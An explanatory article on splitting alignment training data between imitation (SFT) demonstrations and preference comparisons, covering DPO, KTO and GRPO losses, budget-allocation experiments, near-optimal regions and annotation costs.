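# Dividing training data between imitation and preference learning in language-model alignment

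## What each training stage learns from

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text, so given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore train it further, usually in stages. In the imitation stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In the preference stage, it learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. Many developers add a reinforcement stage, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model or an automatic checker scores them.

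The imitation stage learns from example answers, and the preference stage learns from judgements of answers. Somebody has to write, buy or generate both kinds of data, so a team with a fixed budget must decide how much to spend on each.

### One prompt, two kinds of data

A demonstration is a prompt paired with one answer for the model to imitate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, includes one whose prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line per element. The same annotator wrote the prompt and the poem.

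Now suppose the same prompt goes to the model after its imitation training, and the model writes two poems. One covers all ten elements. The other rhymes better but skips boron. An annotator picks the complete one, and the prompt, the two poems and the mark against the winner together make a comparison, or preference pair. This time the annotator has written no poetry at all. (Meta's annotators in fact wrote a new prompt for each comparison, and the two answers came from different variants of the model so that they would differ more.)

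The imitation stage turns demonstrations into a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ when given $x$. If that probability is 0.01, the loss on this demonstration is 4.61 (using natural logarithms); at 0.02 it is 3.91. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each token of the poem contributes separately to the model's update. Developers normally leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum because they want the model to learn to answer users and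 don't need it to predict what users will ask.

### From comparisons to a reward, or straight to the model

The older way of using comparisons relies on a second network, the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used one to build OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and their three-step recipe became the standard. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Its training loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns a gap in reward into a probability. With equal rewards, the annotator picks either answer half the time, and with a gap of 1, the annotator picks the higher-scored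 answer 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the model could start writing kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores mean little.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the second network. Maximizing reward minus a drift penalty has a known exact solution: take each answer's probability under the starting model, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting what is left into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference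 optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w)-m(y_l)]\big)\big],\qquad m(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$D$ is now the set of comparisons. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken at the end of the imitation stage. DPO measures how far training has moved the model from this copy. For each answer $y$, $m(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference model.

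In a toy example, the reference model gives the preferred poem a probability of 0.010 and the rejected one 0.020. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the logarithms of both model-to-reference ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Some steps later, the model gives the preferred poem 0.020 and the rejected one 0.010. The ratios are now 2 and ½, their logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693, and the difference is 1.386. With $\beta=0.5$, the scaled difference is 0.693 and $\sigma(0.693)=0.667$, so the loss falls to 0.405. With $\beta=0.1$, the same shift lowers the loss only to 0.626. Reaching 0.405 would require the odds between the two poems to change by a factor of 1,024 instead of 4, which is why a small $\beta$ lets the model move much further from its reference.

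The DPO loss falls when the gap between the two answers widens, even if the better answer doesn't become more likely. If the preferred poem's probability had dropped from 0.010 to 0.005 while the rejected poem's dropped from 0.020 to 0.0025, the loss at $\beta=0.5$ would be the same 0.405.

### Scoring a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs neither pairs nor written answers, only prompts and some way of scoring. The scores can come from a reward model or from an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether a final number is right. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and each gets an advantage:

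$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ the size of the group and std its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a clip on the size of each update and a penalty for leaving the reference model. Say one answer in four is right and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four fail, every score equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing; Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, who trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon with a close relative of GRPO, discard such groups. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect too. A lone success among 64 answers gets an advantage of 7.9, against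 1.0 when half the group succeeds, so very hard and very easy prompts carry extra weight. For that reason Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of fully open models led by the Allen Institute for AI, subtract the mean but skip the division.

### Who wrote the answers

On-policy data are answers written by the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model). Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model or an old public dataset. Demonstrations are nearly always off-policy, but comparisons can be either. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers from OpenAI's own models in training, while both answers in each pair used to train the reasoning version of Olmo 3 came from Alibaba's Qwen models.

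A model's answers become off-policy as training changes the model, so a team that wants on-policy comparisons can't collect them all before training starts. In the standard DPO procedure, the imitation-trained model writes both answers in each pair before preference training begins, so the pairs are on-policy only at first. GRPO avoids this by sampling new answers throughout training. DeepSeek tested the effect of fresh samples on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model, comparing imitation of correct answers from the starting model with imitation of correct answers from the current model. The two performed similarly early on, but the fresh samples later gave clearly better results on two benchmarks. That test covered one small model in one domain, but Meta addressed a similar concern at much larger scale. Its team expected the reward model's accuracy to decline as the chat model's answers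 changed, so it collected comparisons in weekly batches and used the latest chat models to write the answers.

### What an example shows and what a ranking shows

A demonstration can contain an answer the model would never have produced. If a model always answers with a bare number, sampling it twice and choosing the better number won't yield a worked solution, but a person or a stronger model can write one. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, credit demonstrations with this direct signal. When they ran DPO directly on a base model, the model picked up some step-by-step working but not the exact format they wanted, which hints at why imitation usually comes first.

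The imitation loss raises the probability of one answer at the expense of all others, without distinguishing between a poem that skips boron and a good poem with different rhymes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, adds that errors compound in models trained by imitation. The model practises continuing an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes.

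Comparisons supply the negative feedback that imitation lacks. According to Lambert, imitation adjusts the model token by token, while preference training adjusts it by whole responses. But a comparison only ranks the answers the annotator sees. If both poems omit boron, one is still marked as better, and the pair contains no information about the missing line.

The Olmo 3 team found that the same text could fail as demonstrations but work in comparisons. After imitation training on about two million examples, further imitation of answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made their reasoning model worse. The team then paired such answers with ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo rose from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 66.2 to 70.7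 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The contrast between answers may not explain all of the improvement, since about a sixth of the prompts came from sources that the imitation stage had not used. Still, the result is evidence against treating comparisons as just a weaker form of demonstration.

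### How real pipelines have split their data

The imitation share is the fraction of a data budget used for demonstrations. In the table, this is the number of demonstrations divided by the total number of demonstrations and comparisons, excluding reinforcement learning prompts.

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Imitation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000, by people | about 33,000 prompts, ranked by people | 28% by prompts, roughly 1–6% by pairs |
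| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540, by people | 1,418,091 pairs, judged by people | 1.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 2,268,468, by models | 200,000 pairs, by models | 92% |

InstructGPT's split between imitation and preference data can be calculated by prompts or by comparisons, because labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so 33,000 prompts produce between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for the reinforcement learning stage.

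Meta relied much more on comparisons. Its team set aside millions of third-party demonstrations as too uneven and found that a few tens of thousands of carefully written ones worked better. The team then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Paying people to write answers that the model could already match seemed like poor value, so Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved the effort to comparisons. Including the public preference datasets it also used, Meta had 2,919,326 comparisons, and demonstrations made up less than 1% of all the examples.

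Olmo 3 reverses the proportions, with two million demonstrations and a reinforcement stage that used another 104,869 prompts. Other models wrote the demonstrations, often many for a single prompt, so they cover far fewer than two million distinct questions. The version of Olmo 3 that answers without visible reasoning has a similar balance. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs in that version's released datasets, so demonstrations make up 89% of the total. Rufus-Air goes further, with 9,014,929 demonstrations from public datasets, many of them machine-written, followed by reinforcement stages that each use between tens of thousands and 121,161 prompts. When models write the answers, the number of demonstrations no longer depends on how much annotators are willing to write, and the price of each kind of data changes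 too.

Counting examples also doesn't account for their length. In the Rufus-Air demonstrations, mathematics and coding-agent data make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens the model trains on. Shares measured in tokens or money could be quite different from those in the table.

These figures record what teams did and don't show that any of the splits was the best available. Meta based its stopping point on a reading of 180 examples. The Olmo 3 team tried several sizes of comparison set, but finding the best size for one stage doesn't show whether the same budget would have improved the model more in the other. Testing that would require training the same base model many times with a fixed total budget, changing only the share that goes to each stage.

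## How the best split changes with the number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues ran that fixed-budget experiment in more than 1,000 training runs. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, reused most of the design on more model families and on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Both groups mainly assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, which makes it easiest to see what each kind of example does for the model. Real prices differ, and both groups also tested unequal ones.

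### A thousand training runs

The 2025 experiments used totals of 100 to 20,000 training examples, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them for imitation. For example, with 10,000 examples and a 25% share, the model imitated 2,500 answers and then learned from 7,500 preference pairs through DPO. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 7B (7 billion), and the team checked the results on smaller models from the same families, down to 1 billion parameters. To make so many runs practical, the team used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

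Each model was trained for one skill and then tested on it. Wang and colleagues kept the four skills and nearly all the data sources but scored two of the skills differently.

| Task | Who or what made the data | Score used by Raghavendra and colleagues | Score used by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users wrote the demonstrations; people judged the comparisons | Win rate against a reference summary, with GPT-4o as judge | ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary |
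| Helpfulness | Models wrote most of the answers; people rated them | Win rate against a reference answer, with GPT-4o as judge | Score from a reward model |
| Instruction following | Models wrote the data | Accuracy on IFEval | Accuracy on IFEval |
| Grade-school mathematics | GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and scored the answers in the comparisons | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K |

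The summarization data comes closest to being fully human. For helpfulness, both demonstrations and comparisons came from a pool of rated answers. A demonstration was the best-rated answer to a prompt, and a comparison paired the best-rated answer with the worst. Each counted as one example, which favours comparisons because they contain a bad answer as well as the same sort of good one.

Below about 1,000 examples, imitation alone gave the best scores. Above that, mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons scored best, and the best mixtures had more comparisons, often three for every demonstration. In several cases, a well-divided budget beat a badly divided one two to five times its size. However, using no demonstrations gave poor results, especially in mathematics, where even the best mixture improved only modestly on demonstrations alone.

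The small-budget result may be partly due to the training settings. When 25% of 100 examples go to imitation, DPO has 75 pairs. Two passes through them in batches of 16 make about ten updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was one-tenth of the rate for imitation. A lower rate is normal for DPO, but ten small updates can't change a model much. The paper lists one group of settings for all budgets, so a team with a few hundred comparisons might get better results by tuning the settings.

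Another small experiment had a similar result, though. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using 65 to 325 comparisons, and to recognize paraphrased questions. They found only small gains from DPO after thorough imitation training. On the paraphrase task, accuracy went from 89.87% to 90.05%, in single runs. The comparisons for that task only paired the right label with the wrong one, so they contained no information beyond the labels the model had already trained on.

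### Five thousand examples against twenty thousand

*Balancing the Budget* found that 5,000 examples with a 25% imitation share performed on par with 20,000 at 75% in summarization, helpfulness and mathematics. The paper doesn't list instruction following among the tasks where this held. The result seems to show that shifting the mix from demonstrations toward comparisons can achieve the same performance with a quarter as many examples.

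The counts of each type of example complicate that reading. The smaller budget covered 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger one covered 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. Adding 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 comparisons therefore brought no clear improvement.

Demonstrations of a narrow skill may stop helping after the first thousand or so, or a long imitation stage may leave a model that DPO can improve less. The match between the two budgets is compatible with either explanation. A team that already has 15,000 demonstrations can safely use them all if the extra ones are merely useless, but it should hold some back if they interfere with DPO.

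The mathematics dataset GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations must repeat some problems with different solutions. The preference comparisons used problems from another collection. A shortage of new problems could therefore explain some of the apparent weakness of demonstrations at large budgets.

Two models described as "on par" could also differ by several percentage points without the tests clearly showing it. The summarization and helpfulness tests each used 500 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

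### What counts as one example

The preference for comparisons at larger budgets doesn't seem to depend on DPO's particular loss. Raghavendra and colleagues saw similar curves with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, a method that needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to learn from single answers with a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. They took the name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

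$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-m(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The term $m(y)$ is the same as in the DPO loss. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. The weight $\lambda_y$ controls how much an answer counts, and equals $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones.

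Suppose $\beta=0.5$, both weights are 1, and a good answer is twice as likely as under the reference model, so that $m(y)=0.693$. If the model has otherwise hardly changed, $z_0$ is about 0 and the loss on this answer is 0.414, down from 0.5 at the start of training. If $z_0$ has also risen to 0.693, the loss is back at 0.5. Making a good answer more likely through a general shift in the model's behaviour therefore does not reduce the loss.

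Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad answer for KTO, which matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also halved the data by keeping only one answer from each pair. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on this half still scored 50.0% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for KTO on all the answers and 40.0% for DPO on the full pairs. Pairs are therefore not a natural unit for measuring a data budget, because one answer from a pair can provide much of the benefit of both.

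The agreement between the DPO and KTO curves is weaker evidence about which method makes better use of a budget. According to the KTO paper, the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times that for DPO, and results depend on the learning rate more than on any other setting. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, list a single learning rate for preference training.

Comparisons also vary in how useful they are for training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), models trained on a selected 10% of a dataset beat models trained on all of it in more than 67.5% of cases. The paper measured difficulty by the gap between the two answers' DPO rewards, $\beta[m(y_w)-m(y_l)]$, and used it to select the comparisons. If a team can select comparisons this well, its performance will change with the number of comparisons differently than if it bought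 them at random, and its best share of imitation data could differ too.

### Why small budgets might favour imitation

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. It studies a toy learner, far simpler than a language model, that must make several yes-or-no decisions in a row. In the imitation stage, the learner receives a label for every decision, though some labels are wrong. In the reinforcement stage, it receives a reward only when the whole sequence is right.

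A learner that makes six decisions gets all of them right in 1.6% of attempts if it is 50% accurate on each, and in 53% if it is 90% accurate. The learner therefore gains very little from reinforcement at first, while imitation helps from the first example. Imitation alone beat reinforcement alone when the computing budget was small. With larger budgets the order reversed, because the wrong labels limited what imitation could achieve. Using both stages beat using either one alone throughout the range of limited budgets studied.

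So far this resembles the experiments with language models, but the best share for reinforcement rose with the total budget and then fell. When Patel and colleagues fixed the quality of pretraining and increased only the budget for later training, the best split moved towards imitation, because a longer imitation stage also improved the accuracy that reinforcement eventually reached.

This model counts computation, so it can't be used to decide how many examples to buy. DPO also isn't a close match for its reinforcement stage, because every comparison provides some signal, even when the language model's own answers are all wrong. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that the trend towards comparisons continues beyond 20,000 examples, where the evidence stops.

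### A region instead of a best share

A sweep of five shares always produces a winner, but the winner may be ahead by a fraction of a point and lose its place when the budget changes. Wang and colleagues therefore look for all the shares that do nearly as well. They define the near-optimal region as

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B)=\Big\{r\in[0,1]:\ P(N,r,B)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'\in[0,1]}P(N,r',B)\Big\}$$

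where $r$ is the imitation share, $N$ the size of the model, $B$ the number of examples and $P$ the test score. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the best score that a team is willing to give up. In practice the maximum is the best score among the shares tried.

Take a sweep with these invented scores:

| Imitation share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 58 | 74 | 76 | 73 | 70 |

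The best score is 76. With a 10% tolerance the cutoff is 68.4, so every share from 25 to 100% qualifies, a region 75 percentage points wide. With a 5% tolerance the cutoff is 72.2, and the region narrows to the shares from 25 to 75%, a width of 50 points. With a 2% tolerance only the 50% share qualifies, so the width is zero. A five-point sweep can produce only widths that are multiples of 25 points, and the widths in between come from averaging over several budgets.

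For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the region was 55 to 75 points wide on most tasks at a 10% tolerance. It generally widened with model size in sweeps of Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7 to 8 billion). However, it narrowed slightly for larger Qwen2.5 models on summarization, where the small ones already had wide regions, and its width in mathematics could dip at 14 billion.

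Most of these runs used DPO. The group repeated the Llama experiments with GRPO and found the same general pattern, with more fluctuation, particularly on helpfulness. Most of the GRPO runs trained the model to raise the same metric used in the final test, such as ROUGE-L for summaries. These results show how the split affects optimization of a known metric, but they're weak evidence about the quality of the summaries.

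A 50% share can also fall outside the region even when the region is wide. Wang and colleagues checked how often a fixed 50% share fell inside it for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a 5% tolerance, it fell inside in 20% of cases for Llama on helpfulness, 40% for Llama on instruction following and 60% for Qwen2.5 on instruction following. With a 10% tolerance, these figures rose to 70%, 70% and 100%.

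### What a 10% tolerance can hide

In the invented sweep, imitation alone scores 70 and the best mixture scores 76, so preference training adds 6 points. A tolerance of 10% of the best score allows a loss of 7.6 points, so even a model with no preference training counts as near-optimal. That standard doesn't help a team decide whether comparisons are worth buying. It is better to measure the tolerance against the gain. Keeping 90% of the 6-point gain requires a score of 75.4, which only the 50% share reaches.

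Something close to this happened with Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness. It scored about 2.0 before any training and only about 2.3 after training at the larger budgets. A share could therefore lose about three-quarters of that improvement and still be within ten per cent of the best score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the region may be broad partly because the model had little left to gain.

A percentage of a helpfulness score also has no fixed meaning. A reward model learns only from differences between answers, so adding 10 to all its scores would leave its preferences unchanged. But 2.0 and 2.3 would become 12.0 and 12.3, the 10% cutoff would be 11.07, and the untrained model would pass easily. ROUGE-L has a true zero, but two good summaries of one post can use different words, so competent models may all score within a narrow band. If every share scored between 0.27 and 0.30, every share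 would qualify at 10%, even if readers could tell the summaries apart. The widths for mathematics and instruction following are more trustworthy because those scores are percentages of correct answers.

The relative tolerance also affects the finding about model size. If a small model's best accuracy is 30% and a large model's is 80%, a 10% tolerance allows the small model to lose 3 points and the large one 8. The region can therefore widen with model size even if the choice of share changes accuracy by just as many points. Wang and colleagues call the widening a "fixed-tolerance phenomenon" rather than evidence that larger models are less sensitive to the split.

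The researchers also tested an allowance set in points, based on the smallest model's best score and applied to all sizes. The widening largely remained for Qwen2.5 but weakened for Llama. In mathematics it reversed for Llama, with only one share qualifying for the 8-billion-parameter model at every tolerance they tried. They attribute this to an allowance too small for the larger model, since the smallest Llama was so much worse at mathematics. Even so, every other share lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by more points than the allowance, so a team that cares about points of accuracy would want to get that split right.

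### The missing small budgets

The main widths cover only budgets of 5,000 examples or more. Below that, Wang and colleagues found that scores were noisy and the ranking of the shares was unstable, most visibly for Llama on instruction following and Qwen2.5 on mathematics. Researchers who fit scaling laws often drop early points for similar reasons. But this excludes the range in which Raghavendra and colleagues found that pure imitation worked best, which is also where a small team paying human annotators is likely to be. When budgets from 1,000 examples upwards were included, the Llama regions still tended to widen with model size, though less clearly.

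Random variation could still affect the results above 5,000 examples, because most come from a single random seed, which determines the sample of examples and their order. Three-seed repeats for Llama gave consistent patterns in mathematics and summarization. The repeats didn't include Llama's instruction following or Qwen2.5's mathematics, the settings that had looked least stable at small budgets. A finer sweep with nine shares, also for Llama on mathematics and summarization, produced regions of similar width, so testing only five shares probably didn't cause the broad regions.

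### Whether the two studies conflict

One group found that a good split can match a poor one trained on four times as much data, and the other found that most splits perform about equally well. Both can be true where extra data improve scores only slightly. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points whenever its data quadruple, and the best split scores 70. A split that scores 68 does only as well as the best split would with a quarter of the data, yet it is within a 3% tolerance of the best score.

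The direction of the trend is also undisputed. Wang and colleagues accept that imitation alone works best with about 1,000 examples, and the best split can shift towards comparisons while staying within a wide range of splits that score similarly. The results support using only demonstrations below about 1,000 examples and trying about 25% demonstrations with several thousand. They also suggest that, for the larger models tested, missing the best split by one step of the grid will often lower the score by less than a tenth.

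Raghavendra and colleagues still describe a consistent advantage for comparisons as budgets grow, while Wang and colleagues describe curves that draw together above 5,000 examples. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since a GPT-4o judge can detect differences that word-overlap scores miss. The training may also explain part of it, since the later runs used one pass through the data on most tasks instead of two, and learning rates one-fifth as high in both stages. If the preference stage barely changes the model, the number of comparisons used in it matters less. When Wang and colleagues doubled their learning rates in a check on Llama's instruction following, the region still widened with size, but the doubled rates were less than half those of the earlier experiments.

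### Training and testing on one task

Every model in both sets of experiments was trained for the task it was tested on. Raghavendra and colleagues chose this design to keep one skill from interfering with another, and left out general-purpose preference datasets. A developer of a general assistant, however, has one budget for many skills. The experiments don't show whether training on comparisons of summaries makes a model worse at mathematics, or whether a 25% share that suits each skill separately also suits a mixture of them. Wang and colleagues say that unfamiliar tasks remain an open question, and expect less regular results on them.

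*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) suggests that the value of comparisons may not carry over evenly to other teams' prompts. Several teams built their own demonstrations and comparisons, and evaluators judged each team's models on its own prompts and on prompts from the other teams. For one team, the model trained with imitation and then DPO beat the untrained model on 64% of 50 of the team's own prompts and lost on 2%. On 100 prompts from other teams, it won on 21% and lost on 9%, with ties or joint failures on the rest. The effect of adding DPO after imitation also varied between teams. On other teams' prompts, the model with DPO had 9 wins and 11 losses against imitation alone for this team, and 40 wins and 22 losses for another.

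## Setting the split when demonstrations and comparisons cost different amounts

Teams pay for data in money, but most of the experiments above measure the split in examples. Converting between the two takes one formula. Let $r$ be the share of the money that goes to demonstrations, and let the cost ratio $c$ be the price of a demonstration divided by the price of a comparison. The share counted in examples is then

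$$s=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,c}$$

Suppose a team spends a quarter of a $10,000 budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons. If a demonstration costs $1.00 and a comparison costs $0.67, a ratio of 1.49, the team gets 2,500 demonstrations and about 11,190 comparisons, so demonstrations make up 18% of the examples. If experts write the demonstrations for $10 each, the same $2,500 buys only 250, and their share of the examples drops to 2.2%.

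| Money share for demonstrations | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 75% | 86% | 75% | 60% | 38% | 23% |

Solving the formula for $r$, the share of money spent on demonstrations, gives $r=sc/(sc+1-s)$. A team that wants demonstrations to make up 25% of its examples must spend 33% of its money on them at $1.00 each, and 83% at $10. In the expert case, it ends up with about 830 demonstrations and 2,500 comparisons, whereas spending 25% of its money on demonstrations would give it 250 and 11,190. So "25% for imitation" is ambiguous advice unless it is clear whether the 25% is a share of examples or of money.

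### What a price change does to the best split

Raghavendra and colleagues treat the split as a problem in consumer choice, the branch of economics that studies how people divide a fixed income between goods. At the best split, the last dollar spent on demonstrations raises the score by as much as the last dollar spent on comparisons. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one to the other would raise the score.

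How the split should respond to a price rise depends on how fast the returns diminish. Suppose the score is $a\ln n_D+b\ln n_C$, where $n_D$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons. For any given division of the budget, a higher price then only subtracts a constant from the score, so the best share to spend on demonstrations is $a/(a+b)$ whatever the prices. A team that should spend 25% of its budget on demonstrations when the two prices are equal should still spend 25% if the price of a demonstration rises to $10, even though it will get fewer of them.

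But suppose the model needs 500 demonstrations to learn a format and gains nothing from more. The team should then buy 500 at either price, which takes 5% of a $10,000 budget at $1.00 each and 50% at $10. Real learning curves probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so the team can't choose the split from prices alone.

### What the data cost

The human prices in this literature are less reliable than they look. Raghavendra and colleagues put a human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00 and a human comparison at $0.67. The demonstration range comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which reports what examples cost for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They cost about $0.50 each in one dataset, $0.64 in a second and close to $1.00 in a third, including validation. Those examples are a sentence or two long. A chat answer, such as a poem about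 ten chemical elements, takes much more work to write, so it should cost more than a dollar.

The $0.67 is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which applied Google Cloud's list price for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, to 304 words. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reused the calculation with the same word count. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude from the two human prices that demonstrations cost between one and two times as much as comparisons, although dividing those prices gives a ratio of 0.75 to 1.5.

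*HRLAIF* (2024) reports that human comparisons cost 6.3 yuan per pair, a little under $0.90, with three annotators judging each pair. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific did a much simpler task, labelling TikTok comments for hate speech, at $0.083 per label. They earned £9 an hour, or about $12, which works out to roughly 25 seconds of work per label.

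A team that pays by the hour can estimate its own costs from the time each task takes. At $12 an hour, a three-minute comparison costs $0.60 and a twenty-minute demonstration costs $4. When the same people do both jobs, the wage cancels out, and the ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost equals the ratio of the two times, here about 6.7. This ratio will usually be above 1 because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, people can recognize the better of two answers long before they can write it.

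In 2025, Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* assumed a cost of about $100 per example for expert work. On that assumption, the 600 annotations behind SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost $60,000, while the computing cost $360. Zhu and Kang allow that their data costs could be ten times too high, which would make the price the $10 used above. At $100, a quarter of a $10,000 budget buys 25 demonstrations. The examples they priced were for reinforcement learning, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of demonstrations. Pairing a $10 demonstration with a $0.67 comparison also assumes that ordinary annotators can judge what only experts can write. If experts have to judge as well, comparisons cost more and the cost ratio falls.

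Machine-made data cost hundreds of times less. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison for mathematics data from GPT-4o, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For the comparisons, GPT-4o scored answers from a small Llama model that had first trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so even the cheap comparisons depended on some demonstrations. In the 2026 TikTok study, a label from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001.

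At the 2025 prices, $10,000 split 25 to 75 between demonstrations and comparisons would buy over a million demonstrations and nearly seven million comparisons. A team buying machine-made data will probably run out of good new prompts before it runs out of money. Training costs also start to matter. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computing for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.0003 per example, which is trivial compared with the price of human data but more than a quarter of the GPT-4o price for a comparison.

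### Repricing the experiments

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how much the cost ratio matters by recalculating their results for Llama 3.1 8B in mathematics and instruction following with demonstration-to-comparison cost ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5. Under most ratios, it was best to start with some imitation and then spend more of the budget on comparisons. Pure imitation was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

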